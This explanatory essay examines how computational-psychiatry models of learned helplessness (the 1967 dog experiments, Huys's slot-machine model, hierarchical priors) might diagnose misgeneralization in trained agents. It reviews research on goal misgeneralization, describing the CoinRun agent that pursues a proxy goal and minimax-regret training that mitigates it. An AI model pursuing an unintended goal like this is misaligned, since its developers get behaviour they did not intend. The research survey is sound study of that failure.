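# Using computational psychiatry's models of helplessness to diagnose misgeneralization in trained agents

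## What is being borrowed, and what is it meant to diagnose?

Computational psychiatry explains mental illness with mathematical models of how people learn, draw inferences and make choices. One finding it tries to model is learned helplessness. After a period in which nothing they did made a difference, animals and people often fail to use control that they do have. Since at least 2018, a few researchers have proposed applying such models to machines. Programs that learn by trial and error also apply lessons from one situation to others where those lessons are false. A model of how a dog or a patient comes to believe too broadly that "nothing I do matters" might help find the corresponding error in a program, and perhaps predict it.

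### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The sum is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a situation or an action is the sum the agent can expect from there on. Many algorithms estimate values during training, but an agent gets direct evidence only about the actions it takes. So it has to explore, by sometimes trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. An agent that stops exploring too early keeps whatever mistakes its estimates contain.

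Language models go through the same kind of training after they learn to predict text. The actions are the words they produce, and the reward is a score on the output.

### Giving up, and competently doing the wrong thing

Developers train an agent in some environments and use it in others. Situations unlike those in training are called "out-of-distribution". Misgeneralization is behaviour that suited the training environments but fails in a patterned way in new ones. Two patterns of failure matter here, and they look nothing alike to an observer.

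An agent can give up by no longer trying actions that would now be rewarded, or by continuing to act but learning little from the results. Machine-learning researchers know the second problem fairly well and describe it as a loss of plasticity, which is how fast a trained network learns from further training. According to the summary of that work in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Marc-André Schulz, 2026), a network can become bad at learning new tasks after long training in which the right answers kept shifting, and the damage is greatest when the correct output for the same input keeps changing.

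*Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) gives an example from control engineering of a system that stops trying. "Cautious control" algorithms act less when they are uncertain. This prevents wild overreactions, but acting less also means learning less, so the uncertainty stays high and the whole system can switch itself off. Something similar happens in financial markets, where trading programs shut down when they detect a sharp rise in buying and selling, and so make the swing worse.

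In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent keeps all its skill but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, an agent trained on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran expertly to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could have learned either goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

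Langosco and colleagues also defined goal misgeneralization formally. Their definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that a policy follows in the new environment: p_agt(τ), its probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ), its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies that pursue nothing. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than p_dev(τ), so that its behaviour looks directed at a goal other than the intended one. They could compute the two mixtures in a small grid world, but for the games they relied on judgement about what the agent seemed to be pursuing.

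Raw scores can mislead here because a randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps a lot. The agents of Langosco and colleagues did much better once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about when training is too uniform. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in call for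 different behaviour, and let ε be the amount by which training may fall short of the best possible score (on a scale where the best total is at most 1). If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere can still count as near-optimal. The paper proposes having an adversary choose the training levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best achievable. In theory this rules the failure out, and in the paper's experiments it made the failure less common.

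Machine learning already has a quantitative explanation of the CoinRun agent's behavior, and it comes with a fix. Any model borrowed from psychiatry should be judged against that explanation.

### The dogs of 1967

The psychiatric side of the comparison goes back to an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers there had noticed that dogs given inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have escaped. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) tested whether the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them caused this failure.

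They used three groups of eight dogs. The first group hung in a cloth harness with a panel on each side of the head and received 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. Pressing either panel ended the shock, which otherwise stopped after 30 seconds. All eight dogs learned to press. The second group received 64 shocks in the same harness, but the panels did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock in the sequence, for a total of 226 seconds. These dogs had typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group received no shocks in the harness.

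All the dogs took the same test, and the shocked dogs took it a day later. The experimenters put each dog in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier, set here at the dog's shoulder height. Some of the lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and stayed on until the dog jumped across. A dog that jumped within the ten seconds got no shock. If it had not jumped after a minute, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Each dog had ten trials.

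| Group | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials | Mean failures out of 10 | Mean time to jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could end the shocks | 0 of 8 | 2.63 | 27.00 s |
| Could not end the shocks | 6 of 8 | 7.25 | 48.22 s |
| No shocks in the harness | 1 of 8 | 2.25 | 25.93 s |

A week later the experimenters tested the six failing dogs again, and five of them failed every single trial.

Psychologists call this arrangement a yoked design: two subjects receive the same outcomes, but only one of them controls those outcomes. Since the dogs in both shocked groups received about the same amount of shock, the amount cannot explain why one group later failed. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines control by comparing the probability of an outcome if the animal performs an act with its probability if the animal does not. The animal has control if the two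 probabilities differ for at least one act, and no control if they are equal for every act.

The design is good but imperfect. Eight dogs is a small group, and the experimenters dropped two dogs that never learned to press the panel. Dropping them could have biased the comparison, though perhaps it did not, since one of them later escaped normally in the shuttle box. Schulz credits Church with identifying a subtler weakness. When an animal ends its own shocks, their timing fits that animal's behaviour better than its partner's, and adding more pairs does not remove this bias.

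A second experiment, with nine dogs per group, is also relevant to training because an early experience of control changed how a later lack of control affected the dogs. Some dogs first learned to escape in the shuttle box, then received inescapable shocks in the harness, and then returned to the box. There they escaped almost as well as if they had never been in the harness. While in the harness, they had also pressed the useless panels more than inexperienced dogs did. Dogs whose first shuttle-box shocks had been inescapable were not protected in this way.

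Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when a shock ended. They thought this made the dogs less motivated to act and less able to learn from success. A dog that occasionally jumped and ended the shock often went back to sitting through the next one. These effects match the two ways an agent can give up, by no longer trying and by no longer learning, which is a large part of the analogy's appeal. Whether the dogs learned that their actions had no effect is now disputed, and the original experimenters now favour nearly the opposite explanation, so "learned helplessness" is best kept as a name for the finding.

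### From behaviour to a hidden quantity

Computational psychiatrists want to estimate the quantity behind a visible behavior such as a failure to jump. *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness* (Huys, Browning and colleagues, 2020) describes their models as mostly "generative", which means that a researcher can run a model through the same experiment as the patient and get the same kind of data. The model has a few adjustable numbers, such as how fast it learns or how strongly reward affects its choices. The researcher looks for the settings that make each person's actual choices most probable, then checks whether those settings differ between patients and healthy people. If the model's artificial data look nothing like the real data, the researcher can see that the model is wrong.

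These models are worth borrowing because one behaviour can have several causes. Someone who does not act may get little out of the reward, which psychiatrists call anhedonia, or may doubt that acting would bring the reward about, which is closer to helplessness. *Psychiatry* (Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, 2008) gives each of these causes a separate parameter in a model of choice. It treats helplessness as a prior, which is what a learner assumes about a situation before it has any evidence from it.

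The experiment measured the prior by asking people to imagine a casino with 100 rooms and choose among slot machines in each. They made only eight choices per room, too few for the evidence to outweigh their initial assumptions. People have good reason to try new machines if they assume that a machine that paid well once will pay well again. They have much less reason if they assume payouts are haphazard, since one good result is then little evidence of another. Their willingness to explore therefore gives some evidence of what they assume about payouts, without anyone asking them to state it.

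In some respects, this method seems easy to apply to an artificial agent, because the agent's choices are all on record and its developers can copy it and run it through a task a million times.

### A source of ideas, or an instrument

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) made an early call for this approach in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*. They argued that advanced AI would become too complex to analyse directly, so engineers should model its harmful behaviours as psychological disorders. For instance, long runs of extremely negative reward might leave an agent with something like depression. They wanted a catalogue of machine disorders like psychiatry's diagnostic manual, and they sketched two treatments, which were retraining the agent in controlled settings, as in behavioural therapy, and adjusting its reward signal from outside, as a drug might.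 The paper set out an agenda, without experiments or a worked-out model of any disorder.

Schulz and Dayan gave a better argument for the idea. Choosing well in an uncertain, changing world is too hard for any system to do perfectly, so brains and computers both have to take shortcuts, and some failures will come from the problem itself, whatever system is solving it. One such failure, they say, is behaviour that suits an environment the learner has since left. A child who grows up where promised rewards never arrive learns to take what is available now. If the child moves somewhere reliable, they may keep doing this and never discover that waiting is now worthwhile. Schulz and Dayan note that others have suggested that learned helplessness persists in the same way, and they expect machines to have this problem too. They also acknowledge that computational psychiatry is young and its foundations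 are uncertain.

The proposal has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, models of helplessness are a source of hypotheses. They suggest, for example, that a period of training in which rewards don't depend on the agent's actions could make it slower to explore or learn later, and that earlier success might protect against this. Researchers can test these hypotheses with ordinary machine-learning methods, and a model that is wrong about dogs may still suggest a good experiment. The weak form assumes little, and it has already led to a yoked experiment on copies of a language model.

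In the strong form, the models are a diagnostic instrument. A researcher would fit one to an agent's behaviour, estimate how much control the agent assumes it has, and use that estimate to predict where the agent will fail and what training would fix it. For this to work, something in the agent has to function as a belief about control, and the estimate has to track it rather than, say, the agent's sensitivity to reward. The predictions also have to be better than those machine learning can make without psychiatry. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which researchers should first adapt a psychiatric theory to AI systems and then find the computations it describes in the systems' internal processing.

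There is little evidence so far. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Only three compared competing psychiatric theories, and all three were inconclusive. Helpless behavior is also harder to interpret in a language model, because the model was trained on many descriptions of how helpless people behave and may simply be reproducing them.

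The strong form also suits agents that give up better than agents like the CoinRun one, which tries hard and whose reward depended on its actions throughout training. Like the yoked dogs, the CoinRun agent overgeneralizes: it applies a conclusion that held in one place to another where it is false. But it keeps moving and runs into misplaced coins by accident more than half the time, so with further training it would at least meet some evidence against its habit. An animal or agent that has stopped acting meets no such evidence, so its false belief can confirm itself indefinitely. A model of helplessness is built around that loop. To be useful for goal misgeneralization, it would instead have to explain how widely a learner generalizes a lesson in the first place.

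## How do the models explain a false belief that nothing one does matters?

In computational psychiatry's models, a helpless animal or person draws a conclusion about how much control it has in one environment and starts with that assumption in the next. The reasoning may be sound, but the belief is false because the environments the learner has seen don't resemble its current one. Putting this idea into mathematics requires defining control, which is surprisingly hard.

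### What counts as control

Huys and colleagues start from the intuition that people have more control when repeating an action brings the same result. Such actions have low outcome entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

They also explain why low entropy can't be the whole definition of control. If every action reliably leads to the same outcome, entropy is zero but the choice of action makes no difference. A rat that could bring about anything except the end of the shock would find the outcomes of its actions very predictable, but would have no control over the one thing it cares about.

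Other definitions compare actions with one another. Baratta and colleagues' comparison of two probabilities does this, but it gives only a yes or a no, so an act that raises the chance of escape by one percentage point counts as control. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) suggest a graded measure, the reward for the best action minus the reward for an action picked at random. The table applies this measure to an imaginary animal with three levers and scores the end of a shock as 1.

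| What the levers do | Outcome entropy of each lever | Best lever minus average lever |
|---|---|---|
| Every lever ends the shock | Zero | 0 |
| Each lever turns on a different light, and none ends the shock | Zero | 0 |
| One lever always ends the shock, the others never do | Zero | 0.67 |
| Every lever ends the shock half of the time | High | 0 |
| One lever ends the shock 60% of the time, the others 40% | High | 0.13 |

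Entropy is the same in the first three rows, although the choice of lever affects the shock in only one of them.

The first row also shows that an animal can lack control and be fine, because the shock stops whatever it presses. *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) reports an experiment on this difference between being able to influence an outcome and easily getting the outcome one wants. People interacted in real time with a set of causally linked variables, while the experimenters varied how the variables were connected, how controllable they were and how common rewards were. Low practical control reliably made people behave helplessly. This did not depend on how common the rewards were or how accurate people's beliefs about cause and effect were. The result about beliefs is a little awkward for any theory in which helplessness comes from a belief, though someone with a wrong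 idea of how a machine works can still correctly notice that their attempts to use it are failing.

People also disagree about what control is when no particular reward is in view. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards not yet announced. Depending on what the person wants to maximise, this can mean having many different actions available, many outcomes they can be sure of reaching, or many outcomes they might reach. The paper proves that earlier mathematical measures each capture only one of these, and not all the same one. It lists the measure from *A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (Huys and Dayan, 2009) as maximum outcome entropy. In that measure, a wide range of possible outcomes is a sign of high control, whereas in 2008 a wide spread of outcomes for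 a single action was a sign of low control.

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested what people prefer by having 71 participants choose between pairs of virtual rooms in which a gold coin would later appear at a random spot. For example, one room might let a player reach two of the spots for certain, while another lets the player aim for any of six spots but get there only one time in three. The chance of collecting the coin is the same in both. The researchers' own measure, which has an adjustable preference between certainty and possibility, best explained the choices of 50 participants. About two-thirds of those 50 leaned towards possibility and a third towards certainty. Another 17 participants seemed just to count the available actions. So two people who both report little control may be missing different things, and a model that represents control with one number will treat them as the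 same.

### One number for control

Huys and colleagues knew that outcome entropy was too simple and used it anyway because it keeps the mathematics manageable. Their model is a rule for predicting what an action will pay next:

P(r) = [αB(r) + N(r,a)] / [α + N(a)]

In this rule, r is a possible reward and a is an action, such as playing a particular slot machine. N(a) is the number of times the learner has tried the action, and N(r,a) is the number of those times it gave r. B(r) is how likely the learner thinks r is for an action it has never tried. The model makes B flat, so the learner at first considers all rewards equally likely.

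The remaining number, α, sets how many real results that first expectation counts for. With α = 10, it counts for as much as ten results. If α is 0, the learner assumes that an action will always produce the result it produced the first time, and if α is infinite, the learner never changes its first expectation. Huys and colleagues define the learner's assumed control as γ = −log α, so a small α means high control.

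The slot machines in their imaginary casino paid between 0 and 9 points, so there were ten possible outcomes, each with a starting probability of 0.1. Suppose a machine pays 7 on its first play. A learner with α = 0.1 puts the chance of another 7 at (0.01 + 1)/1.1, or about 0.92. A learner with α = 10 puts it at (1 + 1)/11, or about 0.18. The second learner would need to see 100 sevens in a row to become as sure as the first learner was after one.

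Low control in this sense isn't pessimism. Both learners expect 4.5 points from a machine they have never played. They differ in how much one result tells them:

| | After a payout of 0, expects next | After a payout of 9, expects next |
|---|---|---|
| High assumed control (α = 0.1) | 0.41 points | 8.59 points |
| Low assumed control (α = 10) | 4.09 points | 4.91 points |

After one play, the low-control learner can barely tell a terrible machine from a wonderful one. So it should be less inclined to return to a machine that just gave many points, and less inclined to leave one that just gave few. Huys and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in depressed patients. Caring less about points would affect choices in much the same way, so the pattern alone doesn't show what the learner assumes about control.

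### Why a low-control learner stops exploring

Exploration is where the two explanations come apart. In the model, the learner values a choice by adding the reward it expects now to the value of the best choice it could make afterwards, given what it will have learned by then:

Q(a) = Σ P(r) × [r + max Q′(a′)]

The sum is over all possible rewards r. Q′ is the value of each choice a′ in the next round, calculated after r is added to the learner's record. This is a version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation of reinforcement learning, in which the learner's situation includes what it knows.

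Huys and colleagues illustrate it with machines that pay 1 to 5 points. A player has tried a blue machine five times and got 2 points twice and 4 points three times, for an average of 3.2. An orange machine is untried, so the player expects 3 points from it. With one play left, any player should choose blue. With two plays left, the answer depends on α. For the same two values of α as before, the rule gives these expected totals:

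| | Blue first, then the better machine | Orange first, then the better machine |
|---|---|---|
| High assumed control (α = 0.1) | 6.39 points | 6.66 points |
| Low assumed control (α = 10) | 6.14 points | 6.09 points |

The high-control player should try the orange machine. If it pays 5, the player can go back and expect nearly 5 again, and if it pays 1, the player returns to blue, having lost little. The low-control player does better by staying on blue, because even a lucky 5 on the orange machine would raise its expected payout only from 3 to about 3.2. Both players know the same facts about the machines and want points equally.

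Even the low-control player should try the orange machine if enough plays are left, because a small improvement adds up if it lasts, while trying the machine loses only a fraction of a point. The best choice depends jointly on the learner's prior and how far ahead it looks, and this is also true in the models of outright passivity.

The casino model doesn't itself produce passivity. A player always has to pull something, so a low-control prior leads to unadventurous, unresponsive choices, not to anything like a dog sitting through a shock. To produce that, the model would need a penalty for acting that doesn't apply to doing nothing. The model also has no way of learning α. Huys and colleagues exposed their participants to 50 rooms of erratic machines followed by 50 rooms of mostly reliable ones, in imitation of the animal experiments, and estimated a separate γ for each half. Their rule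 describes how someone with a helpless prior would choose, but a different kind of model has to explain how anyone acquires that prior.

### Learning how controllable the world is

The models usually explain this belief with a hierarchical prior, meaning a prior about new situations that the learner has formed from earlier ones. The learner estimates what its actions do in the current situation and, at a higher level, how controllable situations tend to be. Similarly, a person who moves to a new city might assume that the buses will be about as punctual as those they have known. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Learned helplessness and generalization*, used a model of this kind to explain how helplessness transfers from one task to another. More recently, *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* used a related model in which people apply one general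 belief about whether acting will succeed to different tasks.

An example much simpler than the published models shows how the reasoning works. An agent meets a series of situations, each either controllable or not. It doesn't know what share of them is controllable, so it starts by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a Beta(1,1) prior). After c controllable situations and u uncontrollable ones, its estimate of the share is (1 + c)/(2 + c + u). The estimate starts at one half and falls to 0.1 if the first eight situations are all uncontrollable.

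Suppose each try carries a penalty of 0.2. If the situation is controllable, a try earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and if not, it never earns a reward. The agent that has just come through eight uncontrollable situations puts the probability of control at 0.1. One try is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.11 to it, so if it has only one chance, it should do nothing.

With several chances, the calculation changes. A single success would prove that the situation is controllable, and every later try would then be worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. So consider a cautious plan: try once, give up if that fails, and otherwise keep going. If the agent has T attempts in all and its estimate of the share is p, the plan is worth

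−0.2 + 0.9p × [1 + 0.7(T − 1)]

For p = 0.1, this comes to −0.047 with two attempts and +0.016 with three. An agent that has never had control should therefore still try, as long as it has three attempts left.

| Uncontrollable situations so far | Estimated share with control | Value of a single try | Attempts needed before trying is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 2 |
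| 8 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 3 |
| 48 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 16 |

The last column grows surprisingly slowly. After 48 situations without control, an agent that calculates well and has sixteen attempts left should still risk one of them, but an agent that looks only one step ahead stops trying after three bad situations. Persistent passivity therefore needs a very strong prior, short-sighted planning, or both. A larger penalty for trying would also produce it, but then giving up may be the right decision.

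A try is ten times likelier to fail in an uncontrollable situation than in a controllable one, so after one failure the agent's estimate of the probability that its current situation is controllable drops from 0.1 to about 0.011. A second try is then worthwhile only if the agent has at least 29 further attempts available. An agent with a modest horizon that sensibly tries in a controllable situation will therefore fail by bad luck one time in ten, and then sensibly give up.

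### Good reasoning from a bad sample

This agent's reasoning is sound. Given its starting assumptions and eight uncontrollable situations, 0.1 is the correct estimate, and an agent that guessed much higher would be ignoring its evidence. The estimate will be useful in later situations if they come from the same source.

In these models, the false belief comes from unrepresentative experience. If half of all situations were controllable and an agent met them at random, the chance that its first eight were all uncontrollable would be 1 in 256. But early experience isn't a random sample of the situations an agent will meet later. Experimenters deliberately restrain an animal in a harness, and children grow up in households they didn't choose. The agent overgeneralizes even though its inference is sound, so teaching it logic wouldn't correct the belief.

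One objection is that a very good reasoner would ask why it saw these situations and not others. A dog that understood what a laboratory was, for example, would know not to generalize from its experience there. That is true, and a modeller could add a level at which the learner estimates how its sample came about. But the learner would need evidence for that estimate too, and a learner that has only been in one kind of place has little.

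The false belief sustains itself because once the agent stops trying, it can no longer tell controllable situations from uncontrollable ones. If it is strictly rational, it learns nothing from situations in which it did nothing, and its estimate stays at 0.1. If it mistakenly counts each of these situations as uncontrollable, its estimate keeps falling.

In the mild case, someone outside the loop can break it fairly easily by making the agent try in new situations that turn out to be controllable. After two of these, the agent that had met eight uncontrollable situations has an estimate of 0.25, and a single try is worthwhile again. The agent that had met 48 needs fourteen controllable situations to reach that point. The same arithmetic suggests that early experience of control should protect against later helplessness, as it did for some of the dogs of 1967, because it adds to the count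 of controllable situations.

The same events give the same estimate in any order, so order can matter only by changing the agent's behaviour. An agent that meets uncontrollable situations first may have stopped trying by the time a controllable one arrives, and so never counts it, as it would have if the controllable one had come first.

### What counts as another situation?

When the illustration is applied to the real dogs, its prediction depends on what counts as a situation. The dogs without control received all 64 shocks in one harness. If the harness is one situation, the estimated share of controllable situations falls only from one half to one third, and a single jump in the shuttle box is still worth trying, at +0.1, so the dogs should have jumped. If each shock is a separate situation, the estimate falls to 1 in 66, and an agent would need 21 attempts ahead of it to justify a jump.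 The test had ten trials, so in that case the dogs should have sat still.

Before the experiment, the dogs had presumably spent their lives walking to food and away from trouble, with good results. If all of that experience counted equally, 64 shocks in the harness would only slightly weaken a dog's belief that its actions matter. To predict helplessness, the model has to assume that a dog treats the shuttle box as much more like the harness than like the rest of its life. That is plausible, given the shocks and the experimenters, but the assumption comes from the modeller's sense of what a dog would find similar, not from the counting rule. This gap is serious for anyone who hopes to apply such models to misgeneralization more broadly, because they would mostly want to know what a learner treats as similar.

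The model in *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* (Rigoli, Pezzulo and Dolan, 2016) updates a general belief about control on every trial, so it doesn't have to define what counts as a situation. Two systems compete to determine behaviour. A goal-directed system simulates each available action, predicts the consequences and usually picks the best. A Pavlovian system links a danger signal directly to an inborn reaction, which in the simulated rat is freezing. The less control the animal seems to have, the more often the Pavlovian system determines what it does.

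Control itself has two parts in this model. Specific controllability, S, belongs to the cue in front of the animal and is the value of its best action minus the value of its worst. Generalised controllability, G, follows the animal everywhere. After every trial it moves a small step towards the latest S, whatever the cue was:

G ← G + η(S − G)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* applies this to a simulated helplessness experiment. While a red cue is on, a shock follows 90% of the time whatever the rat does. Then a black cue replaces it, and pulling a chain avoids the shock 90% of the time, while any other action avoids it 10% of the time. One simulated rat gets 500 trials with the red cue before the change, and another gets 7,000. The rat with the longer exposure should have a lower G when the black cue first appears,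 so the freezing reaction should control more of its behaviour.

This rule and the counting rule can both produce a general belief that one has no control, but they differ in how hard that belief is to undo. If S is zero throughout the red phase, G shrinks by the same fraction on every trial. η must then be very small for 500 and 7,000 trials to have clearly different effects. At η = 0.001, for example, G keeps about 61% of its starting value after 500 trials and 0.1% after 7,000, but 64 trials would lower it by only 6%. This doesn't refute the rule, because simulated trials needn't correspond one to one to real shocks, but the rule doesn't explain why 64 shocks were enough to make a dog helpless.

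Once G is close to zero, further bad experience makes no difference to how quickly it recovers. At the same learning rate, G recovers halfway after about 700 trials with full control, whether the rat spent 7,000 or 70,000 trials without control. Under the counting rule, an agent with six times as much bad experience needs about six times as much good experience to return to the same estimate. An experimenter could tell the two rules apart by varying the length of the uncontrollable phase and measuring how long recovery takes.

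Another simulation by Rigoli and colleagues shows that a rat can also get stuck without any belief about control in general. Its best action avoids the shock only 20% of the time, and freezing never avoids it. At first the rat tries different actions, but it still receives many shocks, comes to expect more, and so freezes more. Freezing brings further shocks, which strengthen that expectation. The rat's behavior looks much like that of the agent that has stopped exploring, but the expectation of pain keeps the loop going.

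### When thinking isn't worth the trouble

So far, short-sightedness has been an assumption separate from the agent's bleak prior. In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013) argue that the prior can cause short-sightedness.

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation. In a casino with two machines and ten possible payouts, a player who fully plans five plays ahead has to consider 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of choices and results. No brain does this, and Lieder and colleagues criticize earlier models of controllability for making biologically implausible demands of this kind. In their model, the brain has to decide both how to act and how much of its limited computing power to use on deciding, and they treat the two as one larger decision problem.

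Control limits how much better one strategy can be than another. When people have little control, the best choice is barely better than a random one, so there is little to gain from finding it. In the model, mental effort is therefore more worthwhile the more control a person believes they have. The model reproduces the effect of control on exploration with a realistic amount of computation, and it also reproduces the muted response to gains and losses found in depressed patients. It predicts reaction times too, so experimenters can test it against more than people's choices.

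Boureau and colleagues boil a similar argument down to what they call a "cartoon summary":

net benefit of deliberating ≈ controllability − average reward

The average reward measures how much a learner gives up for each unit of time it spends thinking, which is a lot in a rich environment. If controllability is small, it is better to act on habit or choose at random. The formula is odd as a theory of helplessness because it should encourage deliberation in a place where bad things keep happening. The average reward there is low, so the learner loses little by stopping to think. The formula leads to passivity only if the learner's estimate of its own control falls further than its estimate of the average reward.

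Even so, the idea that low control discourages planning fills a gap in the Beta illustration. The agent with 48 bad situations behind it should still try if it has sixteen attempts left, but it can work this out only by thinking that far ahead. If it considers planning pointless and looks only four steps ahead, it concludes that trying is a mistake. Its pessimistic prior alone wouldn't have stopped it, and neither would a short horizon with an optimistic prior. A moderate loss of faith in its own control could be enough to produce both the pessimistic prior and the short horizon.

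Passivity may also have a statistical reason. Estimating the effect of every action takes more data than estimating how good or bad a situation is overall. If actions make no difference, a learner that ignores them makes fewer errors, because it has fewer chances to mistake luck for the effect of something it did. On this view, a learner with little data should fall back on fixed reactions once it has some reason to think it lacks control.

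These models give several good explanations of how a belief about control could make an agent give up, but they don't show that such a belief is behind any particular case. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* points out that one can also learn not to explore because the average reward for exploring is low, or because rewards are rare. The Beta agent would stop just as firmly if it had full control and each try, at the same cost of 0.2, had only a 15% chance of a reward of 1. It might also stop if each try had a 3% chance of a reward of 10. Trying would then be worthwhile, since the average reward of 0.3 exceeds the cost, but more than half of all agents would get no reward in twenty tries.

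## Do animals and people really learn that they lack control?

The models assume that a learner concludes from experience that it lacks control and carries this conclusion into new situations. There is decent evidence that helplessness spreads from one task to another, at least in people. The evidence that a belief about control causes this spread is much weaker, and the two psychologists who first proposed the idea have given it up for animals.

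### From loud noise to anagrams

A dog that sits through a shock may have learned a habit in the harness, such as holding still, that interferes with jumping. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) addressed this possibility by testing people on tasks that had almost nothing in common, including anagrams, which a hand-movement habit couldn't stop anyone from solving.

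They ran four experiments on 96 students, in groups of eight. Half of the students began by hearing a loud tone 45 times, for up to five seconds at a time. One group could stop it by pressing a button four times. A yoked group heard the same tones, and the experimenter told them there was something they could do, but their button had no effect. The experimenter told a third group just to sit and listen.

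The other students began with card puzzles. Each card showed two patterns that differed in letter, colour, size and border, and the student had to work out which feature the experimenter had chosen as correct. For one group there was no correct feature, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" according to a fixed list. As before, a third group only looked at the cards.

Everyone then took a test they could pass. They had to either stop a tone by sliding a knob to the other side or solve 20 anagrams, all with their letters scrambled in the same order.

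| Experience without control | Later at stopping a tone | Later at anagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Tone they couldn't stop | Worse | Worse on most measures |
| Three insoluble puzzles | Worse | No significant difference |
| Four insoluble puzzles | Not tested | Worse |

The last row comes from a repeat with one more puzzle, which Hiroto and Seligman ran because three puzzles hadn't made students worse at anagrams. Changing an experiment after a disappointing result makes it easier to find an effect by chance, and each group had only eight students. They also replaced six students who couldn't solve the soluble puzzles, which would make that group look better. The replacements can't fully explain the result, though, because students who had only looked at the cards also did better than those given insoluble puzzles.

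The students who only listened to the tones had no control over the noise either, but later they did about as well as the students who could stop it. So hearing uncontrollable noise wasn't enough to make people helpless. They apparently had to try to stop it and fail, as we would expect if people draw conclusions about control from their own attempts.

The students' questionnaire answers give the theory mixed support. Those without control were more likely to think that they couldn't solve the first task and that it was unsolvable. But they didn't report trying less than the others on either that task or the test, although a loss of motivation was supposed to be a large part of helplessness.

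Hiroto and Seligman suggested that they had produced something like a personality trait. They also pointed out that the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, and that nobody knew whether the effect extended beyond the laboratory. This matters a lot for the models, because a student who has just failed at one of an experimenter's puzzles has some reason to be suspicious of the next one. That suspicion is a conclusion about the experimenter, which is far narrower than a belief that one's actions don't matter in general.

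### Why helplessness spreads further in some people

The original theory could not predict how far helplessness would spread or how long it would last. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, tried to fix this by adding a step in which people who find that nothing they do works ask themselves why. If they blame a global cause, one that affects many parts of life, they will expect to be helpless in many situations. If they blame a stable cause, they will expect the helplessness to last. Blaming a cause within themselves also lowers their self-esteem.

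Abramson and colleagues describe a student who studies endlessly, hires tutors, fails anyway and decides that he is stupid. Stupidity is a highly global and stable cause, so he should expect to fail at many other things. If he had instead blamed one badly written exam, he would have little reason to give up on the next. They contrast him with a father who can do nothing for a child with incurable leukaemia. The father is just as helpless, but he knows that no other parent could do better, so he needn't think less of himself.

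Under this revision, the learner's explanation of a failure determines which other situations the learner treats as the same kind, a question the counting models leave open. "I'm stupid" applies to nearly everything, while "that exam was unfair" applies to one exam. In a hierarchical model, choosing an explanation is like choosing the level at which to record the failure.

There is some evidence that explanations matter. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people performed strikingly better after failing if they blamed hard problems rather than their own incompetence. But that experiment compared an internal cause with an external one, so it supports the claim about global causes only indirectly. The revision also creates another problem for modellers, who now have to predict which explanation someone will choose. And Abramson and colleagues said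 they didn't know whether any of this applied to animals, which presumably don't blame failure on their own incompetence.

### What if passivity is the default?

In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) still favoured their original explanation of the experiments, that animals learn they lack control. Forty years later, they concluded that they had it backwards. They now argued that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged pain or threat, and that animals can overcome it by learning that they have control.

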